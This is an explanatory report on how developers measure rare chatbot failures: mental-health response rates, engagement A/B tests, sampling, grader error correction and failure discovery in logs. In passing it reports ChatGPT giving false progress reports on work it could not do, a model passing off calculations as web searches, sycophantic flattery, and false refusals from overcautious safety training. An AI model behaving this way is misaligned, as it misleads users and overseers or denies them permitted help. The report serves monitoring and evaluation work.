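| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week, per 100,000 | 70 | 150 | 150 |
| Messages showing signs, per 100,000 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Fall in undesired responses in production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
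| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable responses on a difficult automated test, before and after the update | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

The first two rows show how often users are in these situations, not how often the chatbot responds badly. For suicide, the count of users includes only those who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while the count of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI describes all these rates as early estimates, partly because any detector of such rare conversations also flags harmless ones. It reported failures in production traffic only as relative reductions, so a fall of 65% could mean that the share of bad responses went from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

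Even small rates involve many people on a service this large. Bentley and colleagues (2026) estimate that roughly 1.2 million users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent. Clinicians could read only a tiny fraction of those conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Experts are therefore most useful for writing definitions and checking samples, while graders review most of the traffic.

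The three measures of improvement are hard to compare. The estimates from production traffic and the automated tests compare the October update with the August version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The gains on the automated tests look the most impressive, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The August version was therefore bound to score low, and the tests could easily miss new faults.

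The clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 responses are better evidence because they do not depend on a grader. But clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. If they had judged half of the responses undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and the reported figures would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. Random errors in the ratings would usually make two models look more alike, so the true reduction could be larger than the clinicians' figures suggest. Still, one clinician's verdict on a single disputed response is weak evidence. Expert ratings also help only if they influence the decision to release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts.

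Graders are not yet a full substitute for experts. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four graders with human experts across 70,000 ratings and found that the graders gave systematically higher scores. They were reliable on how informative a response was, but less so on empathy and safety. The three graders that Jha tested on general requests agreed with crowdworkers about four to seven percentage points more often than with experts. A developer who checks a grader only against crowdworkers could therefore overestimate how well it would do an expert's job.

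### Later work on sensitive conversations

Some risks become clear only over time. A question about a medicine's dose may look harmless unless the user spoke of wanting to die an hour earlier or in a different conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to address such risks (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI, 2026). These are short notes in which a model records warning signs for later use. Mental health experts advised on when the model should write a note and how long ChatGPT should use it. In tests with long conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others.

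In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce provided independent evidence from tests of 77 model versions from at least eight developers. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 kinds of behaviour, and graders looked for them in over 50,000 conversations with simulated users. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these figures are not failure rates in production traffic. *K-Bench* (2026) also found that current models can do very well in high-risk conversations of up to 20 turns.

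The failures that Transluce still found often arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. Some models helped write farewell notes, or wrote fiction that appeared to be about the user's own suicide. Fiction is also hard for annotators to judge, because a novelist could make the same request.

OpenAI has since widened its tests beyond emergencies. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. The company's safety report on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes this test, along with simulated conversations and a separate check on cases users had flagged.

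## Live metrics, A/B tests and the rate of rare failures

Clinicians and annotators read too few conversations to tell how common a failure is, or whether a new version of the model has made it rarer. Developers therefore use programs and graders to check responses in bulk, and they run A/B tests. These methods work well for common failures, but rare ones need far more data, and at very low rates the responses a grader wrongly flags can outnumber the real failures.

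### The metrics Meta tracked

Nie and colleagues list the metrics that Meta's developers computed for successive versions of the social chatbots. Some metrics use a simple rule, such as counting tokens or checking a response for emoji. Others require judgement, so a grader decides, for example, whether a response lectures the user. The table shows the main metrics with the earliest and latest values that Meta published. The prompts came from users or from people testing the chatbots for Meta.

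| Metric | Method | Prompts from | Earliest value (version) | Latest value (version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | Rule | Users | 51.9 tokens (1) | 44.8 tokens (15) |
| Contains an emoji | Rule | Testers | 27.8% (1) | 16.7% (12) |
| Matches a known template | Rule | Testers | 10.3% (4) | 7.9% (5) |
| Wall of text | Rule | Users | 12.2% (5) | 0.9% (14) |
| Preachy tone | Grader | Testers | 26.9% (3) | 18.6% (6) |
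| Breaks the character's instructions | Grader | Testers | 26.6% (2) | 5.8% (8) |
| False refusal | Grader | Testers | 19.6% (1) | 14.6% (15) |
| False refusal | Grader | Users | 48.8% (9) | 20.4% (15) |

A wall of text is a long response without paragraphs or other structure, which is hard to read on a phone. Most rows cover only some of the versions because the developers added and dropped metrics over time. Rules take little compute and always give the same result for the same text, but they catch only what someone has described exactly, so a template rule will miss a new catchphrase until a developer adds it.

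False refusals have the longest record of the graded failures. On testers' prompts, they stayed at about 17–20% in the first four versions, jumped to 29.0% in version 5, and did not fall below 17% again until version 10. Nie and colleagues attribute such jumps to overcautious safety training. On users' prompts, the rate fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rose to 20.4% in version 15. (Their text describes a fall from over 20% to under 5%, which does not match the values in their own table.)

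A team that looked only at testers' prompts would have badly underestimated how often version 9 wrongly refused users. It wrongly refused 19.8% of the time on testers' prompts and 48.8% of the time on users' prompts. That 29-point gap is about as large as the improvement on users' prompts over the next six versions.

### Live traffic and sampled prompts

To produce these figures, the developers sampled prompts for each version, had the model answer them, and scored the answers. No user saw these answers. The developers could do this before release and could give two versions the same prompts. OpenAI uses a similar method to forecast failure rates before a release. The developers' method misses failures that develop over several turns, because the model writes only one response to each prompt. They also filter the prompts in the same way as the conversations they send to annotators, so the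 percentages are not failure rates in production traffic.

Live metrics describe responses that users received. Some of Meta's chatbots repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The developers tracked these loops in production traffic, and their repairs reduced the rate there by 57.8%. They also tracked stock phrases such as "OMG" in production and reported a 60% reduction. Live metrics can include thumbs-downs and requests to regenerate, which a response can receive only after someone has read it.

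A live metric can change even when the model has not. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. For a typical kind, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Among the kinds with the largest swings, though, the differences between models were greater. Some of the variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during these periods. People's requests also change with the seasons and the news, so an increase in failures the week after a release may come from the new model or from a change in requests, such as when students start revising for exams.

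### How an A/B test works

An A/B test avoids this confusion by running both models during the same week. Meta's developers assigned users at random to a test arm, which got the new model, or a control arm, which kept the current one. They usually gave each arm 10% of traffic and compared the results over seven days. Larger arms would have given more precise results but exposed more people to a model that might be worse.

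The two main metrics concern engagement. Breadth measures how regularly people use the chatbots. The developers work out the share of days on which each user was active, then average over all n users in the arm:

breadth = (1/n) × Σ (active days of user i ÷ days in the test).

Someone who chats on two of the seven days contributes 2/7, or 0.29, and someone who never chats contributes 0. Depth measures how much people use the chatbots, for instance in messages sent, and leaves out those who did not use them at all:

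depth = total activity of all users ÷ number of users with any activity.

For either metric, the result of the test is the percentage lift:

lift = 100 × (mean in the test arm ÷ mean in the control arm − 1).

If breadth is 0.200 in the control arm and 0.209 in the test arm, the lift is 4.5%, about what version 11 achieved.

Depth can mislead because it counts only active users. Suppose 50 users in the control arm send 20 messages each. In the test arm, 50 users do the same, and the new model also attracts 10 more people who send 5 messages each. Depth falls from 20 to 17.5, a lift of −12.5%, although nobody sends fewer messages. Developers therefore have to read depth together with breadth.

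The lift also needs a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data. Because the lift is a ratio of two uncertain averages, the interval is lopsided. If the true control mean is 10% lower than the measured one, the ratio rises by 11%, but if it is 10% higher, the ratio falls by only 9%. Meta's developers used Fieller's theorem, which keeps every ratio r that satisfies

|T − rC| ≤ 1.96 × √(s_T² + r²s_C²),

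where T and C are the means in the test and control arms, and s_T and s_C are their standard errors. With means of 110 and 100 and standard errors of 5, the lift is 10% and the 95% interval runs from −3.6% to +25.7%. It extends 13.6 points below the estimate and 15.7 above. Meta's tests had so many users that the two sides differed by only about 0.2 points at most.

Of the eight versions released after the launch, seven improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both. Version 12, for example, gained almost nothing in breadth and lost 2.9% in depth. For each metric, the interval lay entirely above zero in five of the eight tests.

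Engagement can rise while failures become more common. Version 13 had the largest gain in depth, 19.4%, yet the share of responses that were walls of text rose from 1.3% to 6.8%. Version 15 gained 5.0% in depth while false refusals on users' prompts increased. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the flattering GPT-4o update also looked popular in A/B tests. An A/B test can reveal a failure only if the developers count it in both arms.

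### How many conversations a test needs

A model can look safe in a small beta test and still give dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. The same problem of scale affects A/B tests. Suppose that a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations with the current model and 20 of every 100,000 with the new one. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally good. The number of conversations needed in each arm is approximately

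n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, n is about 235,000. The developer would then expect about 24 failures in one arm and 47 in the other. The table gives the result for other rates.

| Failures per 100,000 conversations | Conversations needed per arm |
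|---|---|
| 1,000 → 2,000 | 2,300 |
| 100 → 200 | 23,500 |
| 10 → 20 | 235,000 |
| 1 → 2 | 2.35 million |
| 10 → 12 | 4.3 million |

Detecting a doubling takes ten times as many conversations if the failure is ten times rarer. Small changes also take many conversations to detect, because the required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A service with 50,000 conversations a day that assigns 10% of them to each arm would need 47 days to detect the rise from 10 to 20. To finish in a week, it would need about 336,000 conversations a day.

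These numbers apply only if the developer counts the failure itself. A general metric such as the thumbs-down rate is much less sensitive. If users normally give a thumbs-down in 500 of every 100,000 conversations, and every user who met one of the extra failures also gave one, the rate would rise only to 510. The test would then need 7.9 million conversations per arm. If only 1% of the users who met the extra failures gave a thumbs-down, it would need about 78 billion.

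The formula also holds only if conversations are independent, and they are not when the same few people keep meeting the same failure. A user who writes Excel macros every day could account for several of the 24 expected cases. Meta's developers avoided this error in their engagement metrics by adding up each user's activity before calculating the uncertainty across users. The same approach works for failures, but the test needs more conversations when failures are concentrated in a few users.

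### Splitting the metrics

A failure that is rare overall may be common in one group of users, where it is much easier to detect. Meta's published results include the share of responses in the user's language, starting with version 13 in January 2025, about five months after the public launch. That version replied in the right language to 62.1% of Hindi prompts, 58.2% of Spanish prompts and 44.8% of prompts in romanised Hindi (written in the Latin alphabet). If Hindi made up 2% of all prompts, wrong-language replies to them would be only 0.8% of all responses. Yet this version had the 19.4% gain in depth. By version 15, the shares had risen to 85.6% for Hindi, 98.0% for Spanish and 86.6% for romanised Hindi.

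Developers can also split metrics by feature, such as image generation or role-play, and by conversation length. Splitting by length can mislead because the model affects how long conversations last. If a new model makes a mistake early and annoyed users leave, those conversations end up in the short group, and the long ones may appear to have improved. Language and country do not have this problem because the model has little effect on either during a one-week test.

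Splitting the results into many groups produces many false alarms. Ten languages, four features and five length ranges make 200 groups. If the two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level will flag about 10 of these groups by chance. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups and tests each group at the 0.025% level. But detecting a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 conversations then takes about 608,000 conversations per arm in each group, and rarely used languages may never have that many.

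Developers can instead treat a flagged group as a lead, reading some of its conversations and testing only the flagged groups again on the following week's data. A chance result has a 2.5% probability of recurring in the same direction, so of 10 false alarms, 0.25 on average would pass the second test. This takes an extra week but loses less statistical power than the correction, and reading the conversations may reveal what went wrong.

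### Estimating a rare failure rate

Developers often want to know the failure rate of one model rather than the difference between two. A sample can contain no failures even when the model's true failure rate is above zero. If the model fails in a proportion p of conversations, the probability of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at roughly 3/n when a sample contains no failures. If 100,000 conversations contain no failures, the true rate is probably below 3 per 100,000.

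Small samples provide little evidence about rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study of scheming that found no misbehaviour in 2,800 trials of one model. By the rule of three, the model could still misbehave in up to about 107 of every 100,000 trials. A service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to about 107,000 such cases daily if the trials resembled its traffic.

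Rates estimated from a handful of failures are also imprecise. OpenAI estimates production rates from at least roughly 200,000 conversations per model. If a sample of that size contains four failures, the estimated rate is 2 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 5. A reported doubling from 2 to 4 per 100,000 may therefore reflect only four more failures.

Williams and colleagues apply similar reasoning to new kinds of failure. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 sampled responses. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and limited the risk of missing each one to 0.5%, to keep the total risk of missing any of them to 5%. A failure has to occur about 2.9 times per 100,000 responses to stay within that limit, because it would then appear 20 times on average and be very unlikely to appear fewer than 10 times. The audit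 could miss rarer failures even if the auditors never overlooked a case.

### Sampling where failures are likely

People can label only a limited number of conversations, and random sampling wastes most of their time. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 10 million conversations contain code that destroys data. A random sample of 10,000 would contain only one of these on average. But a search for words such as "delete" might select 1% of the conversations and include 800 of the 1,000 failures. The developer can then draw 5,000 conversations from this group and 5,000 from the rest.

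This is stratified sampling. The suspicious half of the sample should contain about 40 failures, but the developer cannot simply divide 40 by 10,000, because the sample includes far too many suspicious conversations. Each group's failure rate has to count in proportion to the group's share of all traffic:

rate = W₁ × (k₁/n₁) + W₂ × (k₂/n₂),

where W is the group's share, k the number of failures found and n the number of conversations labelled. If the developer finds 40 failures in the suspicious group and none in the rest, the estimate is 0.01 × 40/5,000 + 0.99 × 0/5,000, or 8 per 100,000. The true rate is 10, because the keyword search missed a fifth of the failures.

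The estimate is least certain for the rest of the traffic. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 5,000 conversations there is compatible with a rate of up to 60 per 100,000, far more than the estimate for the whole service. A single failure in that sample would have added 20 per 100,000 to the estimate and more than tripled it. Stratified sampling gives a fairly good measure of the failures that the search can find, but little information about those it misses.

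More gradual methods score each conversation by how likely it is to contain a failure and sample high-scoring conversations more often. They then weight each failure found by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that very uneven weights make the estimate less precise, and recommends checking whether a few heavily weighted cases dominate the result.

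*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies this approach to content moderation and uses a language model to label the cases. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines both ideas by dividing the data into groups and sampling high-scoring cases more often within each group, which offers some protection when the scores are unreliable. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) mixes in a fixed share of ordinary random sampling so that no single case gets an extreme weight. In the example above, if only 500 of the 10,000 labels had gone to the unsuspicious group, one failure there would have added 198 per 100,000 to the estimate.

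### Making a failure more frequent

Another way to save labels is to alter the model so that it fails more often, then use the higher failure rate to calculate the original one. Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they had fine-tuned to write secure code. The model had to write code that compared two secret tokens without the comparison time revealing anything about them. It failed when it wrote an ordinary equality test. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failures, and directly measuring the failure rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand.

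Their method, ALE, uses the difference that fine-tuning made to the probability of each next token. Reversing this change takes the model back to its original state, and continuing in the same direction makes the failure more frequent still. For each possible token, the altered model has

log p_α = log p_base + α × (log p_base − log p_tuned) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and larger values amplify the failure. The researchers first run a cheap scan without labels to find a value of α at which failures are common but have not yet levelled off. In their example this was 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 responses failed.

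They then estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as α decreases. From the token probabilities of the 124 failed responses, they calculate how much less likely each response would become, and they average the results to get the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. They extend a line with this slope to α = −1 to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate. With a hypothetical slope of 1.5, the rate would fall from 12% to about 3 per 100,000. Underestimating that slope by 10%, as 1.35, would more than double the estimate, to about 7 per 100,000.

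In 37 of 41 test cases, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish 1 failure per 100,000 from 10 per 100,000, but often not 10 from 20. The method needs the full token probabilities of both models. It estimates how often a known failure occurs on specified prompts, so a developer who wants the rate in production traffic also has to know how often users send such prompts.

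Other methods need less access to the model or don't require altering it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model but devotes more computation to partly written responses that seem informative about the rare event. According to the paper, reliably measuring an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may otherwise take around a million samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) works without access to a model's internals. It searches for prompts that cause severe behaviour and estimates how likely they are under a chosen distribution. The paper applies this method to excessive resource consumption in 12 models, but the result depends on how closely the chosen distribution resembles real requests.

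### Correcting for the grader's errors

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. In practice, a grader supplies most of the labels, and it misses some failures and flags some sound conversations. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound conversations it passes. Suppose the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 9 of the 10 failures and 0.1% of the 99,990 sound conversations, or about 100. Only 9 of the about 109 flagged conversations are real failures, and the uncorrected rate is almost 11 times the true rate.

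False positives therefore matter far more than missed failures when a failure is rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an educational AI company that runs 21 graders in production. As real failures became rare, even a false-positive rate of 1% overwhelmed the analysts who reviewed the flags. In the example above, that rate would produce 1,000 false flags for every 9 real ones. The company made its graders less strict and checked that they still caught a set of severe failures. For critical cases, it used several graders and stopped as soon as one passed the response, so most responses needed only one grader call.

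If two graders with the error rates above made their mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a response would leave 0.1 false flags and 8.1 correct ones per 100,000 responses. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual but harmless response can mislead both. False flags can also be informative. In content moderation, experts who reviewed them typically found borderline material, so a rise in flags may still indicate that users are having a worse experience.

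Grader errors also mean that A/B tests need many more conversations. If the true failure rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000 conversations, flags rise only from 109 to 118 per 100,000. Detecting that change takes about 2.2 million conversations per arm, compared with 235,000 with an error-free grader.

OpenAI's graders must be more specific than the one in this example, at least for some failures. Williams and colleagues reported disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's responses. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.1% of sound responses would flag about 100 per 100,000, so theirs must have passed at least 99.996% of sound responses. But the 3.7 is the grader's uncorrected count, so we can't tell from it how many of the flagged responses were real failures.

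A standard correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, works backwards from the share of flagged responses:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ 0.899, or 10 per 100,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of cases that both people and the grader have labelled. It also gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this set. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled cases are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

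Ten percentage points is 10,000 per 100,000, so a useful correction for a rare failure needs a far larger calibration set. If the developer estimates the specificity at 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate becomes 66 per 100,000, and if the estimate is 99.89%, the corrected rate becomes negative. To estimate the rate to within 5 per 100,000, people would have to check about 1.9 million conversations without the failure.

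Prediction-powered inference instead subtracts, from the grader's average label, the average amount by which the grader's labels exceeded people's labels in a random calibration sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. Lee and colleagues counter that the Rogan-Gladen estimator stays unbiased when the calibration cases differ from the traffic, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same. This matters for rare failures because a random calibration sample may contain none, so developers have to collect them deliberately.

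A small calibration set is not enough for either method. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, the example grader would wrongly flag one on average. With exactly one false flag, the prediction-powered inference estimate would be 9 failures per 100,000. It would be 109 with no false flags and −91 with two.

Having people check the flagged conversations usually takes less work. The example grader flags about 1,090 of a million conversations, and reviewers would find that 90 of those are real failures. Dividing 90 by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives 100 failures, or 10 per 100,000 conversations. The developer still has to estimate the sensitivity from failures found in some other way, such as through complaints, but this estimate can be less precise. If the grader catches 45 of 50 known failures, its sensitivity is probably between 78% and 97%, which puts the rate between about 9 and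 12 per 100,000, before accounting for chance variation in the number of failures. This works only if the known failures resemble those that users never report.

Comparisons between models are less reliable, because a grader may judge one model's responses more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models' answers to biology questions. A grader can be scored by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. One grader scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. A correction that used the same calibration for both models ranked them in the wrong order of accuracy with high confidence.

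In an A/B test for a rare failure, a tiny difference in the grader's error rate between the two models can look like a real change in the failure rate. If the new model's style raises the grader's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, it adds 10 flags per 100,000 responses, about as many as a real doubling of the failure rate would add. Error rates can also differ between kinds of prompt, which is why *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates them separately for groups of responses. People can remove the false positives from the comparison by checking the flags from both arms without knowing which model wrote each response. This does not help if the grader misses more of one model's failures than the other's.

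## Searching conversation logs for failures nobody listed

A grader can't count responses that delete data without warning unless someone has thought to ask it about deletions. To find failures that nobody has thought of, developers choose conversations that seem worth reading, have people or graders describe what went wrong in each, group similar descriptions and name the groups. They can then turn each named group into a question for a grader and track the answers as an ordinary metric.

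### Reading a sample by hand

In the simplest approach, often called error analysis, someone reads a sample of conversations and writes a short note on anything that went wrong. The reader doesn't choose from a list of failures, because a list would draw attention to those already known. The reader then sorts the notes into categories and counts the notes in each.

Suppose the notes include "deleted whole rows without asking", "overwrote the user's draft" and "assumed American date format". The first two could form a category of irreversible actions, or all three could count as guessing instead of asking. The choice affects the repair, because developers might teach the model to make backups in the first case and to ask questions in the second. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), which sorts robot failures, also concludes that there is no single correct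 set of categories.

For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) first explored WildChat conversations separately. Each then reviewed a sample of 100 conversations, and they agreed on eight main categories of failure. In the "silent mismatch", for example, the chatbot pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that neither mentions the difference. In the "confidence trap", the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

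Checking a single conversation could take extensive research, because some users wanted help with complex code, switched between languages or assumed a deep knowledge of pop culture. Potts and Sudhof therefore used two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to label 1,000 conversations. The models compared their answers and refined their guidelines, while the researchers studied the results and suggested changes.

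When the two grader models chose categories directly from the conversations, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.52. It rose to 0.81 when models first tagged each turn with simple signals, such as a user expressing frustration, and the graders then saw only a report of these tags. But an error in the report could mislead both graders in the same way. The graders could also agree with each other and still disagree with a person.

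Reading conversations at random mostly reveals common failures. By the rule of three, a developer would have to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one in 10,000. Developers who want to find rare failures therefore need a way to choose which conversations to read.

### Looking for conversations that upset the user

At OpenAI, Sheahan used graders that were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The graders searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user had become more annoyed, anxious or discouraged, then checked whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change.

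The graders then explained what had gone wrong, quoted the relevant passages and described the apparent effect on the user. They also scored each problem's severity from 0 (none) to 7 (most severe). The graders had no list of failures to look for. Models then clustered the findings and summarised each cluster. OpenAI used the users' mood only to direct the search and did not train ChatGPT to improve their mood.

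The Excel failure shows why the user's reaction matters. The user's surprised and annoyed reply about the lost data led the grader to conclude that ChatGPT should have asked what the user meant or chosen a method that didn't destroy any data. Without that reply, a grader would have seen working code that fitted one reading of an ambiguous request.

In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited several hours, asked it to go faster and then asked where the finished work was. ChatGPT contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do what it had promised. The grader compared these statements and inferred that the promises had been false. The first promise alone would not have been enough, because it would have looked like a helpful reply to anyone who did not know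 what ChatGPT could do.

Some discoveries were partly luck. One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging another person for a gift card. ChatGPT had earlier advised against asking for money, but then wrote a polished appeal. The grader picked out the conversation because it took the pleas in the message as signs of the user's own distress. It identified a possible romance scam only on closer inspection.

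### How well the search works

Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This gives a search for violations only a modest advantage. Suppose that mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and that 2% of these break a rule, compared with 1% of the others. Given 100,000 conversations, someone who read only the 5,000 in which mood worsened would find a violation in about one in 50, instead of about one in 100, but would miss 950 of the 1,050 violations.

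The figure also understates the method's value, because a user's reaction can explain a failure as well as point to it. Some serious failures barely break the rules. Sheahan classed the Excel macro as a minor violation although the user had lost all the data, so a search for rule violations alone might have given it low priority.

To compare graders, Sheahan built a test from production traffic and from conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 did better than the older reasoning model o3, which did better than o1. Its severity scores were closer to those of human experts, and it had a higher F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision, P) with the share of real problems found (recall, R):

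F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Giving the graders more time to think also improved their severity scores, though by less than using a stronger model.

Problems were more common in this test than in real traffic. In production, the ranking of the graders may still hold, but a larger share of their flags would be false alarms because problems are rarer there.

Sheahan also checked whether the clusters reproduced known differences between models. GPT-5's problems concerned its less colloquial tone more often than GPT-4o's did, which fitted complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. GPT-5 also made fewer untrue statements. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty and correctness. These results matched users' comments on social media and OpenAI's release notes, and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They are good evidence that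 the graders respond to real differences between models, but they cannot show how many unknown failures the graders miss, because this kind of check needs failures that people already know about.

### Failures the search overlooks

Some failures are more likely to please users than upset them. For example, Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude confirmed users' claims to a grand spiritual identity.

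Many other users don't react at all. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those cases, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 9% were mixed, and in the remaining 12% the failure was plainly visible from the user's behaviour.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for a developer who searches longer conversations. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user never replied to the answer. Among conversations with more than one, the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50%, which is still high. The researchers' most common category was the "walkaway", an abrupt, unexplained end to the conversation, and some of those users may have left because they had what they needed.

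Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 single requests from the collection. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so this doesn't tell us whether people would now notice more of the failures. Graders tagged 39.5% of the original answers as generated without a needed clarification, the habit behind the Excel failure, compared with 21.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The share of answers that gave more than the user wanted rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

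A grader can also read the right conversation without recognising what went wrong. The models in WildChat date from 2023 and 2024, and Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that using much more capable graders may have made those models' failures easier to detect. A developer monitoring its newest model may have no stronger grader, and graders have more trouble recognising errors that they could not fix themselves. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* warns that models may also give plausible but incorrect explanations of why something failed.

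Developers can find some silent failures by having graders examine conversations regardless of how users reacted. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that an automated audit of simulated traffic would have caught a model using its browser as a calculator while presenting the calculation as a web search, a behavior few users would have noticed or minded.

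Running a strong grader on every conversation is expensive, so a cheaper program can first select which ones to grade. OpenAI says that LASER, for example, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating. A classifier trained on known failures may favour conversations that resemble them. Reading some randomly chosen conversations as well can reveal unfamiliar failures.

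### Grouping and naming the descriptions

A search of millions of conversations can produce thousands of descriptions, too many to sort by hand. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which examines why teams of language models fail to solve problems together, presents an automated procedure. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe what went wrong in failed attempts, using a prompt that did not suggest any kinds of failure. They then grouped the 700 descriptions into 16 clusters based on the words and word pairs in each.

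The researchers chose 16 clusters because that was the smallest number at which each cluster came mostly from one family of tasks. Adding more only divided the failures within a task more finely. The model then named each cluster from its most typical descriptions. The researchers banned vague words such as "communicate" and "verification", because a name like "poor communication" would fit nearly any failed team and give a developer little idea of what to repair. The clusters led to four grader prompts, and the researchers compared the graders' decisions with those of three experts who worked blind.

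Larger systems usually represent each description as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A common method, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until little changes. It tries to minimise

Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of description i and μᵢ is the centre of its group.

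This objective favours common failures. Splitting a group into two parts with n₁ and n₂ members, whose averages lie a distance D apart, reduces the sum by D² × n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). Suppose 20 descriptions of destructive code sit in a group with 180 other complaints about code. Separating them reduces the sum by 18D², while splitting a group of 1,000 complaints about tone in half reduces it by 250D². If k-means could add only one cluster, it would therefore separate the destructive code only if D were at least about 3.7 times as large for that split as for the tone split. A developer can ask for more clusters, but then has more of them to read.

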